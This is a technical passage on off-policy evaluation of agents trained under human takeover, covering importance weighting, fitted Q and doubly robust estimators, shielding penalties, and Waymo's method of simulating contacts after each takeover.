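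Checking the simulator is harder because the log contains only actions that the overseer allowed. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that Waymo uses closed-course tests to check assumptions such as how the car behaves under hard braking. These tests supply some of the missing actions where they do little damage. They help less with predicting people's behavior, and the same document says that predicting how humans would have reacted to the car is a central difficulty. Waymo does not consider simulation alone sufficient for deciding that a car is ready.

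In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) raise the same objection to training in simulators. Many tasks involve people whose behaviour nobody can simulate accurately, and safety often matters most in these tasks. Simulators are therefore better for training an agent to handle a ledge than a busy junction.

Tamano proposes a model-based remedy that uses earlier observations. Suppose the same path leads to wide and narrow ledges, and the overseer allows fast steps only on the wide ones. The log then has no fast steps on narrow ledges, but it has some among the visits that began on that path. Tamano calculates the weights from the earlier observation, where overlap holds, and combines them with a model of the rewards.

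This works only if the model's error for a given action is the same on both kinds of ledge. If the action "fast" returns 1 on wide ledges and −1 on narrow ones, a model trained on the log may predict 1 for both. Its error is then 0 on wide ledges and 2 on narrow ones. With equal numbers of wide and narrow ledges, the estimate is 1.0 and the true value is 0.4. The method works better with rules that exclude actions for reasons unrelated to their outcome than with an overseer who blocks harmful actions.

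### The takeover as evidence

The overseer's decision to step in gives information about the missing action. Suppose the overseer steps in only to prevent a loss of at least d. Because slow returns 1, fast can return at most 1 − d, and the ledge's value is at most 1 − 0.6d. If d is above 2/3, this upper bound falls below 0.6, so the detour is better, even though the data contain no fast steps. If the overseer also steps in to prevent very small losses, the takeovers hardly narrow the bounds.

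Many training methods skip this calculation and penalise the rejected proposal instead, one of the options in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares agents that received −100 for each blocked action with agents that received no such feedback. The agents without feedback failed to learn the safety constraints. RLIF's negative reward for takeovers relies on the same idea.

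Saunders and colleagues tested a penalty combined with human oversight on three Atari games. For four and a half hours, a person blocked every action that would have caused a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle into a forbidden zone in Pong. A classifier trained on these decisions then took over the blocking. No further catastrophes occurred in Pong or Space Invaders, and the death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

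This approach fits the case where the missing actions are the harmful ones, and it can learn without an accident. But a takeover does not prove that the agent's action would have caused harm. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) examined reports from companies testing self-driving cars in California. Human drivers started 86 per cent of the switches to manual control on average, some of them as a precaution. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings, the agent's action was about equally good whether or not a person took over.

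*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes that a model learn from human decisions only where people are very confident and outcomes are missing, and from observed outcomes everywhere else. In a takeover log, the model would treat fast steps as bad where overseers always stop them and use the recorded returns where some get through. A later version of the method, in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), did best in every simulation except the one designed to break its assumptions. Agreement between overseers is weak evidence if they share a bias. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) likewise warns that errors in a blocking rule can block the best safe actions.

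Even correct penalties may not keep an agent safe once a person stops blocking its actions. In a Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues, a person first blocked the agent from entering a forbidden zone, which counted as a catastrophe. The agent then continued training without blocking but with large penalties for entering. It learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the rate settled above zero because the agent periodically forgot the penalty and had to enter the zone again to relearn it.

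## Estimating how the agent would perform alone

Before removing the overseer, an engineer needs to know the agent's unaided value:

V_alone = E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … | a_t drawn from π at every step]

A figure for how the agent would perform alone applies only to one frozen version of the policy and one mix of starting situations. Engineers often look at the success rate under supervision or the takeover rate instead, but neither measures solo performance.

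### Why success and takeover rates mislead

Suppose a trip over the ledge succeeds if it returns 1. The table shows four combinations of agent and overseer.

| Agent goes slow | Overseer | Takeovers | Success, supervised | Success, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | stops 90% of fast steps | 54% | 94% | 40% |
| 40% | stops 50% of fast steps | 30% | 70% | 40% |
| 70% | stops all fast steps | 30% | 100% | 70% |
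| 100% | takes over at random | 30% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows show the same agent, whose takeover rate drops from 54 to 30 per cent only because the overseer pays less attention. The last three rows have the same takeover rate, but the agents succeed alone on 40, 70 and 100 per cent of trips.

A stricter count treats every takeover as a failure. It gives 40, 40, 70 and 70 per cent, which is correct in the first three rows and too low in the last. As long as the overseer's presence doesn't change the task, this count cannot exceed the true rate on average, because the agent would also have completed alone the trips it completed without a takeover. The count is an easy lower bound to compute, but a very loose one if people often take over as a precaution.

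### Replacing missing outcomes with predictions

Fitted Q evaluation trains a critic for a frozen policy. Starting from any initial estimate Q_0, the program repeatedly looks for the function Q_(k+1) that minimises

E[(Q(s,a) − r − γ Σ_a' π(a'|s') Q_k(s',a'))²]

over the executed steps in the log. It then averages the final estimates over the agent's own choices at the start. The target is the same as for Sarsa on the agent's own actions, so neither the gate nor the human policy appears in it.

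On the ledge at h = 0.9, this gives the correct unaided value of −0.2, even if the log contains 50 fast steps instead of 60. But if a network overestimates the value of the fast action as 0.94, the estimate becomes 0.96.

A second approach is to learn a model of the environment, run the agent's policy in it many times and average the returns. According to *STITCH-OPE* (2025), such a model needs the dynamics, the reward and the condition that ends an episode. Robotics researchers now take this approach with models that generate video. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives WorldEval and Ctrl-World as examples, but notes that accuracy over one step does not guarantee reliable predictions over many. For example, if a model keeps a simulated arm on the right course with probability 0.99 per step, only about 61 per cent of 50-step attempts stay on course throughout.

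*Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned model to estimate how the agent would have performed without human takeovers in a driving simulator. Starting from the state in which the human took over, a network takes the agent's proposed steering angle and predicts the next state and reward. The agent's policy then chooses the next action, and the process repeats for a fixed number of steps. If a second network predicts a crash, the agent's total predicted reward becomes −1. Comparing this total with the human's rewards indicates whether the takeover helped.

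A crash predictor needs examples of crashes, and a good human overseer prevents most of them. In this experiment the human steered at regular intervals, whether or not the car was in danger, so collisions could still occur in training. If the human stepped in only before crashes, the predictor would have far fewer crashes to learn from.

In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) object to both kinds of prediction because their bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

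### The doubly robust estimator

Jiang and Li combine predictions with importance weights. For a single decision, each logged step contributes

V̂(s) + w·(r − Q̂(s,a)), where V̂(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q̂(s,a)

The estimate is the average over the log of the sum of two terms. The first is the model's prediction for the agent policy. The second is the model's error on the logged step, multiplied by the importance weight w = π/b.

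Suppose the model is right about slow but predicts 0.94 for fast. Then V̂ is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.94 = 0.964. The slow steps need no correction. Each of the 60 fast steps has an error of −1 − 0.94 = −1.94 and a weight of 10. Together they add 0.06 × 10 × (−1.94) = −1.164 to the average, so the estimate is 0.964 − 1.164 = −0.2, the correct value.

In a large log, the remaining error is

Σ_a (b(a)·ŵ(a) − π(a)) · (G(a) − Q̂(a))

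where ŵ is the weight the analyst used and G(a) is the true average return. Each term multiplies an error in the weights by an error in the predictions, so it vanishes if either factor is zero. The next table uses only the agent's own steps. The wrong weights are the 2.17 per step that an analyst gets from a gate model that ignores the proposed action.

| Weights | Prediction for fast | Weights alone | Predictions alone | Doubly robust |
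|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | right | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Right | 0.94 | −0.2 | 0.96 | −0.2 |
| Wrong | right | 0.74 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Wrong | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

When both the weights and the model are wrong, combining them hardly helps. With takeovers, this is more likely than the term "doubly robust" suggests, because one hidden fact can make both wrong. On the icy ledge, where the log omits the ice, a model fitted to the logged fast steps predicts their average return of 1.45. This matches the log, so the correction term is zero. The estimate is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.45 = 1.27, the same wrong answer as plain weighting.

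Even when the estimate is unbiased, a poor model makes it noisier than using no model, while a good model makes it much steadier. With the correct weights and a model that predicts 0.94 for fast, the estimate is −0.01 from a log with 50 fast steps and −0.39 from one with 70. Plain weighting, which uses no model, gives −0.10 and −0.30. If the model predicts −0.8 for fast, which is nearly right, the estimates are −0.18 and −0.22.

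For longer trips, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at every step, working backwards from the end:

V_t = V̂(s_t) + w_t·(r_t + γV_(t+1) − Q̂(s_t,a_t))

If the predictions are perfect and nothing is random, every trip over three ledges gives an estimate of exactly −0.6, however large its weights. Their variance theorem shows that perfect predictions don't remove the variance caused by randomness in the rewards and the environment. Randomness on the third ledge is still multiplied by all three weights, so 10,000 trips average it out only as well as 43 trips by the agent alone would. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) avoids multiplying weights along a trip. It instead weights each state by how often the agent alone would visit it, relative to how often it appears in the data. The estimate is accurate if either this ratio or the value function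 is accurate.

Jiang and Li add that the estimate is unbiased only if neither the policy nor the predictions were fitted to the steps used in the formula. Evaluating an agent on the replay buffer it was trained on breaks this condition, so the engineer has to keep some episodes out of training or collect a new supervised log after freezing the policy.

The choice of weights can also cancel the benefit of the model. *JUBILEE* describes a case in which the estimated probabilities make the model's prediction drop out, leaving plain importance sampling. The same happens on the ledge if the analyst estimates b by counting actions in the same log they evaluate, because the weighted average of the predictions then equals V̂ exactly, whatever the predictions are.

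### What each estimator needs to know about the gate

| Estimator | Needs from the gate | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | no probabilities | guesses about rare actions |
| Learned environment model | no probabilities | errors that build up over many steps |
| Importance weighting | probabilities of takeovers or of executed actions | a wrong gate model, large weights |
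| Doubly robust | the same probabilities, but they may be wrong if the predictions are right | gate model and predictions both wrong |

All four still need overlap and a log that includes everything relevant to the gate's decisions. The probabilities can also change as the log grows. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) therefore proposes a running estimate of the chance of an override, with recent decisions weighted most heavily. The estimate uses only moments when the machine was in control and had not asked for help.

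### How the estimators compare in tests

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compared estimators on the problem of choosing which cases receive a limited number of treatments. With the exact logging probabilities, the typical error was 3.6 per cent of the true value for predictions alone, 3.7 for the doubly robust estimator, 5.2 for self-normalised weighting and 7.2 for ordinary weighting. When the researchers replaced the exact probabilities with estimates, the error of ordinary weighting rose several-fold, while the doubly robust estimator's error hardly changed.

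The benchmark also tested whether the effective sample size can warn of a bad estimate. It was a useful warning when the probabilities were exact, but when they were poorly estimated, a higher effective sample size eventually went with a worse estimate. The ledge example shows how this can happen. A gate model that ignores the proposal gives all 460 agent steps the same weight, so the effective sample size looks perfect even though the estimate, 0.74, is bad.

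*Application of Propensity Score Models and Causal Estimators in Observational Studies* (2026), a simulation study with 1,000 repetitions per setting, also found that the doubly robust estimator tolerated one wrong model. When both models were wrong, it still had less bias than weighting or prediction alone. That result is more encouraging than the last row of the ledge table, but it depends on how wrong the two models are. Both studies concern single decisions, and neither includes an overseer who reacts to bad proposals, so they are weak evidence about long robot tasks with takeovers.

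*Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four estimators side by side: a learned model, fitted Q evaluation, self-normalised weighting and a weighted doubly robust form. Disagreement among them is a useful warning, but agreement is less reassuring because all four use the same log and the doubly robust form takes its predictions from fitted Q evaluation. The study also mixes 5 per cent of uniformly random choice into its estimated behaviour policy. In the ledge example with a perfect overseer, this would give the fast action an estimated probability of 2.5 per cent and therefore a finite weight, but the log would still contain no fast steps to weight.

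Sometimes the outcome to be estimated is a person's judgement. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, a 2023 conference paper by Gao, Gao and colleagues, covers ratings that people give only at the end of an episode. A network first divides each rating into per-step rewards whose discounted sum must equal the rating. Another term in the loss pushes the network to give similar rewards to steps that look alike in a learned summary of the data. Standard estimators, including fitted Q evaluation and the doubly robust method, then use the reconstructed rewards.

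They tested this method on brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, a tutoring system for college students and a simulated question-answering task. It estimated human ratings more accurately than existing estimators applied directly, for example by assigning the whole rating to the last step. The method would be harder to apply to takeovers. An operator may give a low rating partly because taking over was tiresome, and that part of the rating would not exist if the agent worked alone.

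### Simulating the rest of the drive

Developers of self-driving cars have the most practical experience with this problem. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, and 65,000 miles without one in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020.

For every takeover, Waymo runs a simulation with the software version that was driving at the time, starting from the car's position, speed and acceleration at that moment. At first, other road users move exactly as recorded. If the simulated car never overlaps with any of them, Waymo counts no contact. If it overlaps with one, Waymo replaces that road user's recorded movement with a model of human collision avoidance, which includes a reaction time and limits on how hard people can brake or swerve.

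The second stage is necessary because people react to what the car does. In the paper's example, the car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. Replaying that driver's recorded path behind a car that kept slowing would produce a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

Waymo reported 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. There were actually 20 real contacts, but two would have been more severe without the operator, so Waymo counted their simulated versions instead. Of the 20 real contacts, 19 happened with an operator present, a rate of 3.1 per million miles. Replacing two of those with their simulated versions and adding the other 27 simulated contacts gives 46, or 7.5 per million. The supervised record alone would have understated the estimated rate without an operator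 by more than half.

Takeovers also changed which kinds of contact appeared in the record. Of 16 rear-end contacts, 14 were real. In most of these, another car ran into a Waymo car that was stopped or slowing, which an operator can do little to prevent. Of 15 contacts at an angle, typically at junctions, 14 were simulated, as were five of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag.

More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Since there were 29 simulated contacts, there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers, and counting each one as a failure would have been far too pessimistic. But with so many takeovers, the estimate is sensitive to the model of other people. Waymo's model gives one fixed response to each situation, although real drivers are sometimes distracted. If leaving out distraction hid an average contact risk of 0.1 per cent per takeover, the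 count would be missing more than 29 contacts.

The fixed response can also produce contacts that would not have happened. In one simulated crash, a car driving on the wrong side of the road hits the stationary Waymo car at 29 miles per hour. Waymo assumed that this driver was impaired or very tired and would not have swerved. According to the paper, its simulations can err in both directions and cannot show definitively what would have happened. They also cover only the first few seconds and leave out any collision after the first.

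### What driverless mileage has added

The 65,000 driverless miles were too few to check the simulation. They included one collision, and Waymo extended the period to September 2020 to include it. The expected number of contacts over that distance is 0.5 at the estimated unaided rate and 0.2 at the supervised rate, so one collision is consistent with both. Telling the two rates apart reliably would take nearly two million driverless miles with the same software on the same roads.

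Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind people would report to the police in its first million miles without a driver. Waymo says that by June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, points in the same direction. It covers crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a 68 per cent lower rate of crashes that people would normally report to the police. Of Waymo's 89 such crashes, the researchers excluded 25 from the driverless rate because they happened under supervision. Other companies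 do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their rates.

These records measure unaided performance directly, but they don't validate the 2020 simulation. In that paper, the rate of contacts that set off an airbag in any vehicle was 1.15 per million supervised miles with simulated contacts included and 0.33 without them. The driverless rate in Phoenix through June 2026 was 0.30. The simulation may have been too pessimistic, or the software may have improved a great deal since, and data from different software versions can't show which explanation is right.

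### Test runs without takeovers

Most robot studies avoid the estimation problem by testing the trained agent without human control. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) runs each policy 50 times in a held-out test environment without an expert, and separately reports the takeover rate during training. Sygkounas and colleagues trained their agent in a residential landscape and tested it over 100 episodes in a coastal one.

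Unaided runs need no model of the gate and no assumption about hidden information. On the ledge, 162 unaided visits also give as precise an estimate as 1,000 supervised ones. If a failure means only a dropped part or a restarted simulator, testing the agent directly is almost always better.

Testing the agent alone works less well when failures are rare and severe. If an agent succeeds in all of 50 trials, its true failure rate could still be almost 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. To show with the same confidence that a car does no worse, its developers would need about 14 million driverless miles without such a crash. If the car were dangerous, the test would put other people on the road at risk. Waymo treats its driverless record as a retrospective check and uses other methods to decide whether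 its cars are ready.

An agent can drive alone in a simulator or on a closed track without crashes injuring anyone. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in both settings. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills examined and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. These results were enough, without a takeover log, to show that it should not begin unaided tests on public roads. For a much better system, the result would depend more on how realistic the simulated traffic was.

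### How to check an estimate from a log

A convincing check would compare the estimate with unaided runs of the same frozen policy, started from the same mix of situations. The analysts should record their estimate and its margin of error before seeing the results, because they could otherwise adjust the gate model until the estimate matched. Choosing at random which episodes run without an overseer would prevent people from reserving the easy ones for the agent.

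Estimators can first be tested in a simulator. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) sets out a suitable protocol for estimators in general. It treats one model as the true environment, generates logs from it with a known behaviour policy, and tests how well different methods choose among candidate models for evaluating a policy. For takeovers, the behaviour policy would have to include a simulated overseer. Several overseers would be better, including some who react late or respond to recent progress, because an estimator may work only for the takeover rule its designers had in mind.

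A single match between the estimate and the unaided result is weak evidence that the method is unbiased. In the ledge example, comparing a log of 1,000 supervised visits with a test of 1,000 unaided ones could not reliably reveal a bias smaller than about 0.17. The check therefore has to cover many agents and overseers, and the 95 per cent intervals should contain the unaided result in about 95 per cent of cases. It should also include agents that fail alone but look good under supervision, because a biased estimate would lead people to approve them.

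When the worst failures are too dangerous to test, developers can check the estimate only on milder ones, such as light contacts at low speed. An accurate estimate for mild failures supports using the method for severe crashes only if overseers prevent both kinds in a similar way. Waymo's figures give reason to doubt that they do, since operators prevented most of the predicted contacts at junctions but few of the predicted contacts from behind.
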